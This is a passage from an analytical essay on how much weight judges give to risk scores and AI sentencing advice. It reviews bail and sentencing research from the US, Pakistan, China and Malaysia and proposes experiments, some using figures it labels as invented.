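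About half of the participants in each experiment failed a check that they had read the case properly, which left 787 and 860 people for the main analysis. The human source was a judge, which also limits how far the results apply to a sentencing court. An ordinary citizen may feel obliged to respect a judge's opinion, but a judge has less reason to feel that way about a probation officer's. Watamura and colleagues describe another experiment, by Hayashi and colleagues, in which mock jurors followed sentencing requests from both human experts and an AI, but gave the experts more weight when they wanted a heavier sentence in a grave case. Neither study found that people placed special trust in machines, but neither tested judges.

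A study with judges could use meaningless numbers and source labels together. Imagine that judges sentence offenders in hypothetical cases after seeing either 24 or 60 months, chosen at random. The researchers describe the number as a meaningless file code, as a recommendation from a probation officer with a good record, or as a recommendation from a tool with an equally good record. The records must match, because a better one would justify more weight. They then compare average sentences after the high and low numbers:

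| Description of the number | Difference in average sentence | Weight on the number |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless file code | 4 months | 0.11 |
| Probation officer's recommendation | 12 months | 0.33 |
| Tool's recommendation | 14 months | 0.39 |

On these invented figures, anchoring would account for about 4 months of the tool's influence and trust in machines for 2. The other 8 months would come from judges treating the number as a serious recommendation, either because it was informative or because it offered protection from blame. This division assumes the effects add up, but they may not, since a judge thinking hard about whether a recommendation is sound might be less anchored by it than by an arbitrary number.

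### Public and private decisions

Public scrutiny should make an inattentive judge follow wrong advice less often, because expecting people to examine her work gives her a reason to read the whole file. But it should give a judge who fears blame more reason to stay close to the advice, especially when the advice is jail.

Researchers could give judges the same hypothetical cases, tell half the judges that their names and decisions would be published alongside the tool's advice, and promise the other half anonymity. Some case files would contain a fact that contradicted the tool's recommendation of jail. If the public group followed that recommendation more often but recalled the fact just as well afterwards, fear of blame would explain the difference better than inattention. If judges deferred mainly because they would privately regret going against the advice, publicity should make little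 difference.

How judges protected themselves from blame would depend on what they expected critics to look at. Careful reading protects a judge who must explain how she decided. If the public will see only that a released defendant has hurt someone, agreeing with the tool may protect the judge more than careful reading does.

The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges who handled bail hearings in four large American courts and found both kinds of response (*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, 2024). One judge didn't mind criticism of the decisions but worried that the public might suspect inattention, and so prepared with extra care. Another admitted sometimes using a risk score to justify a decision when the victim wanted the defendant locked up. A third said that a judge without time to read the whole file might go straight to the score.

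A judge can cite a score without being influenced by it. The judge who used one to answer a victim might have made the same decision without it. Or the judge might have dared to make the decision only because the score was there, as Albright's account of Kentucky suggests. Esthappan found that judges generally cited scores when it was politically useful and set them aside when it was not. They faced no political consequences for being harsher than a score suggested, but could for being more lenient.

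The fear of blame has some basis. Albright describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

Elections can show how judges behave under greater scrutiny. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared bail judges who faced a competitive partisan election with colleagues who did not. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The rates at which defendants missed court or were rearrested changed little.

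The study covered 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election, according to Angelova and colleagues' online appendix. Over the whole period, judges released 67% of the people the tool recommended detaining, so they could have followed its recommendations much more often.

Learning and trust in machines are poor explanations for a change that came and went with an election, since neither a tool's accuracy nor a judge's faith in computers is likely to rise and fall with elections. The pattern also gives no sign that scrutiny made judges more attentive, which should have improved their decisions. Fear of blame fits much better. But an election might make judges tougher on dangerous-looking defendants even without a tool, and judges who had one would then agree more often with its recommendations to detain. A court could test this by withholding the advice in randomly chosen cases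 around an election. If judges became just as tough in those cases as in the rest, the campaign would have changed their severity and not the weight they gave the advice.

Scrutiny can also push judges away from advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 paper by the same three economists, finds that the bail judges who made worse overrides were also more likely to overreact to highly salient events. In an example Esthappan gives from this research, judges became harsher than the tool recommended after a local defendant on release in an unrelated case was arrested for a violent crime. Fear of blame may therefore increase agreement with recommendations to detain and reduce agreement with recommendations to release, so researchers should count the two separately.

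A judge who used the advice only as information would respond the same way on both sides of each comparison below. The last column lists other reasons judges might respond differently.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Mechanism it helps to isolate | What else could cause a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level with or without a recommendation | The predicted risk | Protection from blame | Obedience to the law, or agreement with its aims |
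| Advice before or after a first judgment | The content of the advice | Anchoring | Skimming the file, or reluctance to change a stated view |
| High or low irrelevant number | The facts of the case | Anchoring | Very little, if judges know the number is meaningless |
| Machine or human source | The recommendation and the source's record | Trust in machines | The human adviser's official standing |
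| Public or private decision | The case and the advice | Protection from blame, as distinct from inattention | Greater severity under scrutiny, with or without advice |

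## Checking whether judges still respond to the facts of the case

A court can check whether judges still respond to the facts of each case, whatever their reasons for following a tool's advice. Advice that makes judges more objective should reduce the effect of irrelevant facts on their sentences but not the effect of relevant ones, whereas deference should reduce both.

Suppose researchers write four versions of a burglar's file. Two of them include a police letter proving that one conviction on his record belongs to another man with the same name. In one version with the letter and one without it, his photograph shows him looking unkempt, and in the others he looks neat. The tool uses neither the letter nor the photograph, so it recommends 30 months every time, and the researchers tell the judges which facts it uses. Different judges sentence different versions, some with the recommendation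 and some without. These are invented average sentences, in months:

| | Unkempt, no letter | Unkempt, letter | Neat, no letter | Neat, letter | Effect of letter | Effect of appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 36 | 24 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Advice, judges more objective | 34 | 22 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Advice, judges deferential | 33 | 27 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 3 |

The more objective judges still take off 12 months for the letter, but they now add only 2 months for the burglar's unkempt appearance. The deferential judges give the recommendation a weight of 0.5, which halves both effects. Their longest and shortest sentences are 9 months apart, compared with 14 for the more objective judges and 18 without advice, so a court that measured only the spread of sentences would prefer the deferential judges.

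Real results could fall between these patterns. If the effect of the letter dropped from 12 months to 10 and the effect of appearance from 6 to 1, the court would have to decide whether reducing the influence of appearance was worth the weaker response to the letter.

The test works only if the tool lacks the relevant fact and the judges know this. A judge who thinks the tool has already corrected the record has good reason not to discount the conviction again. If the tool had used the letter, a judge who copied the recommendation would seem to be responding to the letter herself.

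### Consistent machines, unadvised judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used a design like this to compare judges with a language model. They took their materials from an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters had varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy swayed the judges. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, showed the opposite pattern, responding strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, much as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

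Posner described a similar result in an April 2026 lecture, according to UChicago News. When asked which jurisdiction's law applied to a case, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error.

The judges may not have been wrong to respond to sympathy. A Washington Post column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the result could show either their fallibility or their wisdom. Posner thinks strict rule-following may be a weakness, and asked the lecture audience whether they would want law students to be judges. The question is harder at sentencing, where the law often allows judges to consider things that make a defendant sympathetic, such as remorse or a hard childhood. Researchers who want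 an irrelevant fact for a sentencing experiment need one that nobody would defend considering, such as the defendant's looks.

Unlike *Judge AI*, which concerns an appeal, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, is about sentencing. The researchers compared 123 retired judges with GPT, Gemini and Claude on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. They prompted the models in several ways, including giving them a few examples or asking them to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers take this closeness as a sign of accuracy.

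They acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argue that a model that passes this test is closer than the judges are to any plausible right answer. That does not follow. Suppose three judges would give 24, 36 and 48 months, and a model always recommends 40. The model is 4 months from the judges' average of 36, while the judges are 8 months from it on average. But if the correct sentence is 24 months, the model is wrong by 16 months and the judges by an average of 12. Closeness to the average is good evidence of accuracy only if the judges' errors roughly cancel out.

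Both studies measure the machine's consistency, and neither shows how a judge decides after seeing the machine's answer. Researchers could test this by reusing the studies' materials, for example by giving half of the judges in the war crimes appeal a memo from a language model. But a memo that always followed precedent would make deference look like objectivity, because a judge who copied it would respond more to precedent and less to sympathy without having read the file. Some judges should therefore receive the memo written for the version of the case with the other precedent, so that the memo is wrong for their file. Judges who follow the precedent in the file even when the memo contradicts it are still applying the law themselves. The original 31 judges would be far too few, because dividing them by sympathy, precedent and whether they received a memo would leave about four in each group.

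Each Haifa case would need two versions, one with a relevant fact that the models do not see and one without it. Each judge could sentence one case with a model's recommendation and the other without. If judges who read the same version typically differed by about 12 months, 123 judges giving two sentences each could measure how much the recommendation changes the fact's effect, with a standard error of about 3 months. That is barely enough to detect a drop in the effect from 12 months to 6, like the one in the burglary example.

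### When a risk score reverses the effect of an irrelevant fact

In one experiment, researchers did combine a risk score with a fact that should not matter, as *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes. Judges read about a defendant's offence, criminal history and social background, and some also saw an estimate of how likely the defendant was to reoffend. These are the chances that they chose incarceration:

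| | Without the risk score | With the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |

Judges were 13.7 percentage points more likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant when they didn't see the score, but 16.8 points more likely to incarcerate the poor one when they did. The effect of wealth reversed and became slightly larger, although it should have shrunk if the score had made judges either more objective or more deferential.

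The score may have changed what judges thought they were deciding. A judge thinking about blame may go easier on a poor defendant, who had fewer choices, while a judge thinking about risk may see the same poverty as a reason to expect another crime. If so, the judges were still using the facts of the case, but the score had changed how they interpreted them. As in Dane County, the two changes almost cancel out in the average.

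### What overrides show

Overrides offer a way to test how judges use the facts in real cases. A judge who overrides the tool did not simply copy its advice, but she may have been reacting to something important in the file or may have been in a bad mood. Her overrides should improve on the tool's choices if they rest on relevant information the tool lacks, and make those choices worse if they rest on noise.

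In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this using 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations: 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

A judge may override a tool just because she is stricter or more lenient than the people who set its cut-off. To separate this from disagreement about who is dangerous, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

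effect of discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those released (17.5%) commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or are rearrested. If she had instead released the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores, only 120 (15%) would have done so. Her discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. If she had differed from the tool only in how much risk she would accept, she would have released the 800 with the lowest scores, and the difference would be zero.

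The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is the selective labels problem again. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Those judges' cases show roughly what would happen if everyone below that score went free. To estimate this more precisely, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

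They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. The differences between judges were not just luck, because a judge whose earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's had, on average, a rate 0.69 points above it in her later cases.

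Angelova and colleagues also report that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random. This estimate is much less secure. It falls to 41% without the adjustment for when cases were heard, and to 20% when only missed court dates count as misconduct. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stayed between 76% and 98% under different definitions of misconduct and ways of extending the trend.

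Most of the judges would have predicted misconduct better by following the tool. Those who beat it did not override it significantly more or less often than the others, and they responded similarly to its recommendations. At the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, release rates fell by 16 percentage points among the better judges and 13 among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The better judges therefore gave the advice about as much weight on average but chose better cases in which to depart from it, so a court cannot identify them by counting overrides.

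### What the better judges used

The city suited this research because bail judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The report contained the risk scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, along with details the algorithm did not use, so the researchers could see most of what a judge knew when she decided.

Both groups of judges treated the facts that the algorithm used in much the same way. For example, among defendants with the same risk score, both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole. They differed more in how they used private information, as these changes in the chance of release show:

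| Fact in the report | Better judges | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 points | −9.1 points |
| No telephone number | −6.4 points | −9.6 points |
| Violent charge against an adult | −4.4 points | −2.0 points |
| Aggravating factor, such as a threat to others | −0.5 points | +2.3 points |

Violent charges and aggravating factors predicted misconduct, but an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number did little to predict it. The better judges thus came closer to the objective pattern, although the difference for telephone numbers could be due to chance. In a survey of 28 of the judges about when to require money bail, the better ones also reported giving less importance to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

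But these facts explain only a small part of the gap. Judges who did worse than the algorithm had misconduct rates 3.5 points above the algorithm's on average. Their regular habits in using all the information the researchers had recorded from the reports accounted for only about 1 point of this. The better judges' rates were 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and their regular habits in using that information accounted for almost none of the advantage. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive, and it does not show most of what the better judges knew or did.

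Some of their advantage may not come from prediction. They ordered drug or alcohol treatment 9 points more often than the other judges and supervision 13 points more often. If those conditions prevent misconduct, these judges may have got better results by helping the people they released, as well as by choosing better whom to release.

As mentioned earlier, some judges overreact to a violent arrest in an unrelated case. These arrests also provide a natural test of whether irrelevant facts affect judges' decisions, because such an arrest is almost no help in assessing the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested. Over the four shifts after hearing one of these cases, judges who did worse than the algorithm had a release rate 5.6 percentage points lower, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the groups is just short of the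 usual standard for statistical significance.

Across all judges, the decline mainly affected people whom the tool recommended releasing. It was about 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Judges still reacted to somebody else's crime even when they had a risk score. They might have reacted even more without it, but every judge in the study received advice, so the study cannot show whether the tool made judges more or less objective.

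### How much noise is there to remove?

If judges' decisions contained little noise, advice could not make them much more objective. One way to estimate the noise is to build a statistical model that predicts a judge's decisions from the recorded facts. The model applies her usual habits, good and bad, to every case. It leaves out her moods and any information she has that the recorded facts do not reveal. If the model's decisions are better than hers, the factors it leaves out make her decisions worse overall.

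In their 2018 study of bail judges, Kleinberg and colleagues built a model to predict the judges' decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model was better at reducing crime than the judges themselves. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges likewise did worse than a model of their own decisions, but the 10% who did better than the algorithm also did better than their model. Most of these judges' departures from their usual patterns were therefore mainly noise, but a few judges' departures contained useful information. Advice that pulled every judge toward the recorded facts would help most of them but could harm the decisions of those few.

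Bail judges also make systematic mistakes. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges did so when predicting the risk of misconduct. The test uses the same New York data as Kleinberg and colleagues. It starts from the charitable assumption that a judge predicts accurately, knows things about defendants that the records omit, and pursues her own aims as well as she can (UChicago Crime Lab, 2024). The researchers conclude that she makes systematic mistakes only if her decisions cannot fit that assumption.

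Suppose a judge releases some people with long histories of missing court, and 40% of them miss court again. She also jails some people with clean histories, of whom at most 25% would have missed court. If a person's history matters to her only as a sign of risk, she could have done better by her own standards by jailing some of the first group and releasing some of the second. Private information can't explain her decisions, because she had already considered everything she knew about the people in the first group when she released them, and 40% still missed court.

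In the 2022 working paper, Rambachan found that these judges responded too weakly to the difference between defendants with very low and very high predicted risk. A judge who learned from a good risk score would therefore treat those defendants more differently than before. This is another reason not to equate objectivity with similar sentences or bail decisions, although advice should still reduce differences between judges who see the same defendant.

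Rambachan also simulated replacing judges with an algorithm. Replacing them only where they made systematic mistakes never made outcomes worse, and improved them by up to 20% on a measure that combined missed court dates with detention. Replacing them in every case could make outcomes up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to each harm. A tool could therefore correct many mistakes, but mostly in cases of very high or very low risk.

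### When the judge has other aims

All these comparisons are open to the omitted-payoff objection. A judge who jails a low-risk man to protect a frightened witness, for example, will seem to have misjudged the man's risk. Rambachan proves that this objection cannot be answered from the decisions alone, because if every fact about a defendant might affect the judge's aims, some set of aims will justify any pattern of decisions. Rambachan's estimate for New York therefore depends on assuming that certain facts, such as earlier missed court dates, matter to judges only because they predict risk.

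That assumption is fairly reasonable for bail, where the law requires judges in both cities to consider only the risk of misconduct. Some judges may have ignored the law, but two findings suggest that other aims do not explain the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the gains Kleinberg and colleagues simulated remained after allowing for the possibility that judges cared about defendants' jobs or marriages. Angelova and colleagues found that at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within each group studied, including those defined by race, age and the seriousness of the charge.

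The objection is much stronger at sentencing, which has several lawful aims, and Angelova and colleagues say their method is hard to use there. For example, a judge may give a short sentence to a 19-year-old with a high risk score because she thinks young people deserve less blame, and a later arrest would not prove her wrong.

The test with the burglar's file avoids most of this problem. Whether a judge cares about deterrence, rehabilitation or desert, she should not punish a man for another person's conviction. Researchers do not need to know her aims or the right sentence, as long as they choose a fact that matters under all the aims the law allows. But the test works only for such facts. It cannot show whether judges still give proper weight to a hard childhood, because judges reasonably disagree about what that weight should be.

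### Seeing a fact and giving it weight

AI advice could weaken a fact's effect on the sentence either because judges give the fact less weight or because they no longer notice it. Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks, of the University of Amsterdam, are most concerned that judges will stop noticing. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026), they argue that debates about AI in court concentrate on judges' discretion and overlook the more basic ability to register the important facts of a case and appreciate their value. They call this ability judicial perception.

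They consider three hypothetical cases in which judges use different AI tools. They accept that such tools might sometimes sharpen a judge's perception, but think they are more likely to draw her attention away from the details of the case, distort how she sees them or entrench her existing biases. They expect that, over time, judges will lose some of their skill and the public will find court procedures less fair.

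Their concern overlaps with the inattention explanation. It implies that a legal right to override the advice is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a judge may never notice the fact that would lead her to use it. But hypothetical cases can only show that judges could miss such facts, not how often they do.

A version of the burglary experiment could measure it. After sentencing, the researchers would take away the file and ask judges which facts it contained, mixing true ones with false ones to discourage guessing. The two explanations could then produce the same fall in the letter's average effect for different reasons:

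| | Judges who noticed the letter | Reduction if they noticed it | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 80% | 15 months | 12 months |
| Advice makes judges notice less | 40% | 15 months | 6 months |
| Advice makes judges give the fact less weight | 80% | 7.5 months | 6 months |

Van Domselaar and Banks would be right about attention if judges with advice noticed fewer relevant facts, especially facts the tool did not use. It would be evidence of lost skill if judges who had used a tool for years also missed more facts in cases without advice than similar judges who had never used one. Van Domselaar and Banks's prediction would look wrong if judges with advice noticed just as many relevant facts and gave them just as much weight. Judges might even notice more if a tool that summarised the criminal record left them more time for the rest of the case.

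A memory test measures only part of what van Domselaar and Banks mean by perception. A judge might remember that a defendant cares for a disabled brother without considering how the defendant's imprisonment would affect the brother. Van Domselaar and Banks also consider perception valuable in itself, so they could still object to a tool that weakened it without changing any sentence. Comparing sentences could not settle that part of the disagreement.

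The bail research offers only limited evidence on whether long use of risk scores erodes judges' ability to find useful information that the algorithm lacks. The mid-Atlantic city had given its judges scores since the mid-2000s, and some of them still seemed to have this ability, so long use evidently does not destroy it in every judge. The other judges may have lost it or never had it, since the study did not measure how well anyone judged before the city introduced the scores.

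## How court rules and pressures change the weight judges give to advice

A judge who thinks a tool's recommendation is wrong may still follow it because of how her court is run. The court may require a written explanation whenever she overrides the tool but not when she follows it. Her supervisor may read the explanations, or her annual appraisal may include a count of her overrides. Or she may have forty cases that week and no time for extra paperwork.

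Changing when or how judges see the advice will have little effect on a judge who follows it to avoid filling out a form or answering to a supervisor. Institutions can also lead judges to give advice less weight, for instance when nobody tells them where to find it.

### Changing the rule and keeping the advice

Researchers can measure a rule's effect by keeping the advice the same and randomly assigning judges to different rules. One group gives no reasons, a second gives reasons only for overrides, and a third gives reasons for every sentence. The second group is the only one in which overriding takes more work than agreeing. The third group is useful because writing reasons might make judges read more carefully, whatever they decide. If the average weight on the advice is 0.5 in the second group and 0.3 in the other two, requiring reasons only for overrides accounts for 0.2. The remaining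 0.3 comes from something else, such as learning or anchoring.

The pattern of sentences offers another clue. Averaging shrinks every disagreement with the tool by the same proportion, whereas a fixed amount of paperwork removes small disagreements and leaves large ones alone. Suppose the tool recommends 30 months and a judge will change her sentence by up to 5 months to avoid writing an explanation:

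| Judge's own view | Averages, with a weight of 0.5 | Must explain any departure | Must explain sentences above 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 months | 31.5 | 30 | 33 |
| 38 months | 34 | 38 | 36 |
| 48 months | 39 | 48 | 48 |

If judges must explain any departure, many sentences should match the advice exactly and the rest should not shift toward it. If they must explain only large departures, sentences should cluster just inside the limit. But if the limit is 36 months, some judges would choose that sentence without the rule, because they like round numbers and 36 months is three years. The court could check by moving the limit to 33 months and seeing whether the cluster moves too.

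If the rule is later removed, the weight judges give the advice should fall back quickly, assuming they were only avoiding paperwork. If it stays high, they may have formed a habit or learned that the tool is good.

### Pennsylvania: a sentencing tool that judges ignored

In July 2020, Pennsylvania's courts introduced a sentencing tool that almost no judge used. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes interviews with 23 court officials, including 15 judges. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision.

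The tool adds up points for facts such as age and criminal record, to a maximum of 18. Someone under 21 gets 5 points for age, and someone over 49 gets none. Judges never see the total. If it is low or high, the sentencing form is marked "Additional Information", and otherwise it is marked "NA". "Additional Information" is a recommendation to order a presentence report, which might help the judge find an alternative to the usual sentence. The state's sentencing commission had planned to show judges the scores, but dropped this after more than a hundred mostly hostile public statements. As a result, the people rated safest and most dangerous get the same label.

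Judges already had settled habits for ordering these reports, and none of them wanted to change. Some ordered one in every trial case, some only in serious cases and some almost never. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant may spend that time in jail. One judge refused to impose "8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so". Others did not know where on the form the recommendation appeared. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's training campaign, and judicial training had wider problems. For example, one judge was attending an online training session during the interview with Pruss.

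Pruss argues that these organisational problems explain the judges' behaviour better than distrust of algorithms. Most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing and said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines. Even judges who were enthusiastic about other risk tools ignored this one. About half of the judges worried that it overlooked a defendant's humanity, but this was usually a secondary reason for ignoring it. Interviews cannot establish how much each cause mattered, and only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. But the commission's data support the main finding, since judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

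The agreement rate would be especially misleading here, because a judge who orders a report in every trial case complies with every "Additional Information" recommendation without reading any of them.

Ignoring the tool did not make these judges more objective either. Most of them never found out whether its advice was good, so they would have ignored excellent advice too. A fixed weight of 0 has the same basic fault as a fixed weight of 0.8, because neither changes with the quality of the advice.

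### What judges take training to mean

Training can have unintended effects on how much weight judges give to advice. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight American judges, all from courts that used the PSA, to think aloud while making bail decisions in invented cases. One judge described the PSA's introduction as a kind of pilot programme and said, "I've been asked to defer to the PSA", even when its recommendation seemed burdensome for the defendant.

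One of the researchers had attended the training and remembered it differently. The trainers had told judges that they kept final discretion, but also that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. A cooperative judge might hear the second part as an instruction. If trainers say something similar before a randomised trial, some of the tool's measured influence will be obedience to the trainers. Researchers should therefore record what judges are told and ask them afterwards what they think the court expects.

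One of the other judges never looked at the PSA's recommendations in court and thought it was invalid for domestic violence cases. Another accepted recommendations at either end of the scale but examined the individual risk factors when they fell in the middle. A third followed the recommendation for the sake of consistency when it was close to the judge's own view. This judge behaved like the one in the table who must explain any departure, even though no form was required. A wish to be consistent can slightly discourage disagreement, as having to fill in a form does.

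Yacoby and colleagues also tried to help the judges understand the tool by showing how its recommendation would change if one fact were different, such as the number of missed court dates. At first the judges thought the defendant's record had actually changed. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them. Four of the judges had received extra training on this and could explain the idea correctly beforehand, but it did not affect their decisions.

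In Pakistan, training had a much larger effect on how judges used a language model. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot that is built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and can search Pakistani judgments and statutes. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: 1,197 received the chatbot and training in how to use it, 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course.

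Compared with judges who had no access to JudgeGPT, those trained to use it logged in about 56 more times and sent 212 more prompts, while those who had access but took only the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent 25 more. The specific training also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and ask fewer open-ended legal questions, which they had been warned were likely to produce invented answers.

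In about a fifth of all prompts, judges delegated substantive work to the chatbot, such as assessing the right decision or writing an opinion with little direction. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure deference, because the judges may have rejected what the chatbot wrote.

The trial's main outcomes do not measure deference either. At the median level of exposure to trained judges, a district resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1%, and the quality of written opinions seemed, if anything, to improve. But judges could work faster and produce clear opinions whether they used JudgeGPT to polish their own reasoning or signed whatever it wrote. Appeals might fall because the losing side reads a fluent opinion and concludes that it has no chance. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet study how often higher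 courts reversed the decisions, because appeals in Pakistan can take years.

Researchers could learn more from the chat logs by matching them to the final judgments. When a judge asked JudgeGPT how to decide a case, they could see whether she followed its answer. To measure the chatbot's influence, they would also have to randomly assign the position it takes, as in the experiment with professional analysts.

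### China: warnings about unusual sentences

Some Chinese courts check a judge's sentence against a computer's prediction. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China*, a platform at the high court of Jiangsu province reads the case file, predicts a sentence and issues a warning if the actual sentence differs from the prediction by more than a fixed threshold. Elsewhere, a judge in a drunk-driving case can select facts such as the blood alcohol level and see the average sentence in similar cases. Shanghai's 206 system, which the city's high court developed with the technology company iFlyTek, also recommends sentences based on past cases.

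The Oxford Institute reports that judges may officially disregard recommended sentences, and that the Supreme People's Court reaffirmed their discretion in its 2022 guidance. The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin Global (2026).

Some commentators say judges have much less freedom in practice. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo draws on fieldwork and documents to argue that algorithms are turning courts into closely managed bureaucracies. According to Luo, a judge whose draft triggers a warning must justify the draft to the court's leadership before proceeding. Judges in one Jiangsu court told Luo that their platform for drafting judgments offered "multiple-choice justice". The Decoder, citing the South China Morning Post, reports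 that a Supreme Court rule requires judges to consult AI and explain in writing any decision to reject its advice. This report is second-hand and seems to conflict with the official descriptions.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a judge can have a legal right to depart from a prediction and still face an unpleasant meeting if she does. Luo's account is plausible and, if it is right, Chinese judges are under stronger pressure to conform than judges in any of the American courts discussed so far. But Luo does not say how many sentences this pressure changes. A judge who receives a warning might correct a real mistake, give in to her superiors, or explain her reasons and keep the sentence.

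No published study appears to isolate the effect of these warnings on Chinese sentences. The best-known figures, from Shanghai, compare prosecutors' recommendations made with and without AI, but the cases were not randomly assigned. Jiangsu's fixed threshold could support a better study. If sentences cluster just inside the threshold, and the cluster moves when the court changes it, the warning system is causing some of the conformity. Researchers could also test whether judges changed drafts that narrowly triggered a warning more often than drafts that narrowly avoided one.

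Such a study would still miss any influence that comes before the judge's draft. According to the University of Cologne article on Shanghai, prosecutors may show defendants the system's predicted sentence when negotiating a guilty plea. A defendant told to expect three to five years may accept a recommendation near the lower end, which then reaches the judge as an agreement between the parties. Defence lawyers cannot use the system and often do not know that the prosecutor has, which makes it hard for them to challenge its prediction.

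The predictions may also reinforce themselves. If judges move their sentences toward a forecast based on past cases, and the system is later retrained on those sentences, its new forecasts will be based on a narrower range of outcomes. Sentencing would become more uniform without anyone deciding that the old differences were unjustified.

Heavy caseloads could add to the pressure. Zheng reports that judges in Shenzhen handled 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 with the help of an AI system. If they worked the same hours, the average time per case fell by a third. That would be worrying if they saved the time by skimming the evidence, but if they saved it by typing less, they may have had just as much time to read.

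### Malaysia: departures without explanations

Malaysian judges seem to face much less pressure to follow their sentencing tool. In GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, Abang Iskandar, a senior judge, said that the tool's recommendations are not binding and that judges can depart from them when a case has features the tool does not consider. At the time, the tool considered personal details such as age, employment and marital status, and whether a court had previously acquitted the person.

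In 2021, Malaysia's judiciary announced that lower courts on the peninsula would start using a similar system, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026). The system considers criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of drugs, but bases its recommended range on past sentences from Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo. A judge in Kuala Lumpur who follows it will therefore sentence more like courts on Borneo, whether or not the two regions used to sentence alike.

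There is still little evidence on how judges respond. The Khazanah Research Institute found that judges followed the tool in a third of cases, all involving rape or drugs according to MalaysiaNow (2022), but this agreement rate does not measure how far the tool moved their sentences. If a judge would have given 6 months, the tool recommends 12, and she gives 10, her sentence does not match the recommendation even though she moved two-thirds of the way toward it.

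As of July 2026, the Oxford Institute could identify only a limited number of cases in which Malaysian judges had used AI sentencing tools. In one, the trial court imposed a longer sentence than the tool recommended, and an appeal court then reduced it without explaining why. The courts were evidently willing to disagree with the tool and with each other, but without reasons, an observer cannot tell whether either court had found something the tool missed. Requiring judges to explain overrides makes overriding more work, but it also records why they depart from the advice. Asking for reasons in every case, including when judges follow the tool, would keep that record without favouring the tool.

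No published study seems to compare Malaysian sentences with and without the recommendation. The phased introduction on the peninsula could allow such a comparison if similar courts started using the tool at different times.

### Would it help if judges followed the tool more?

If judges often reject good advice, a court might want to push them toward it. The strongest case for doing so comes from a bail study for the research organisation RAND. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who followed them at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who did so at a low rate. Yet reoffending rates did not differ between the defendants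 assigned to each group of judges, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more.

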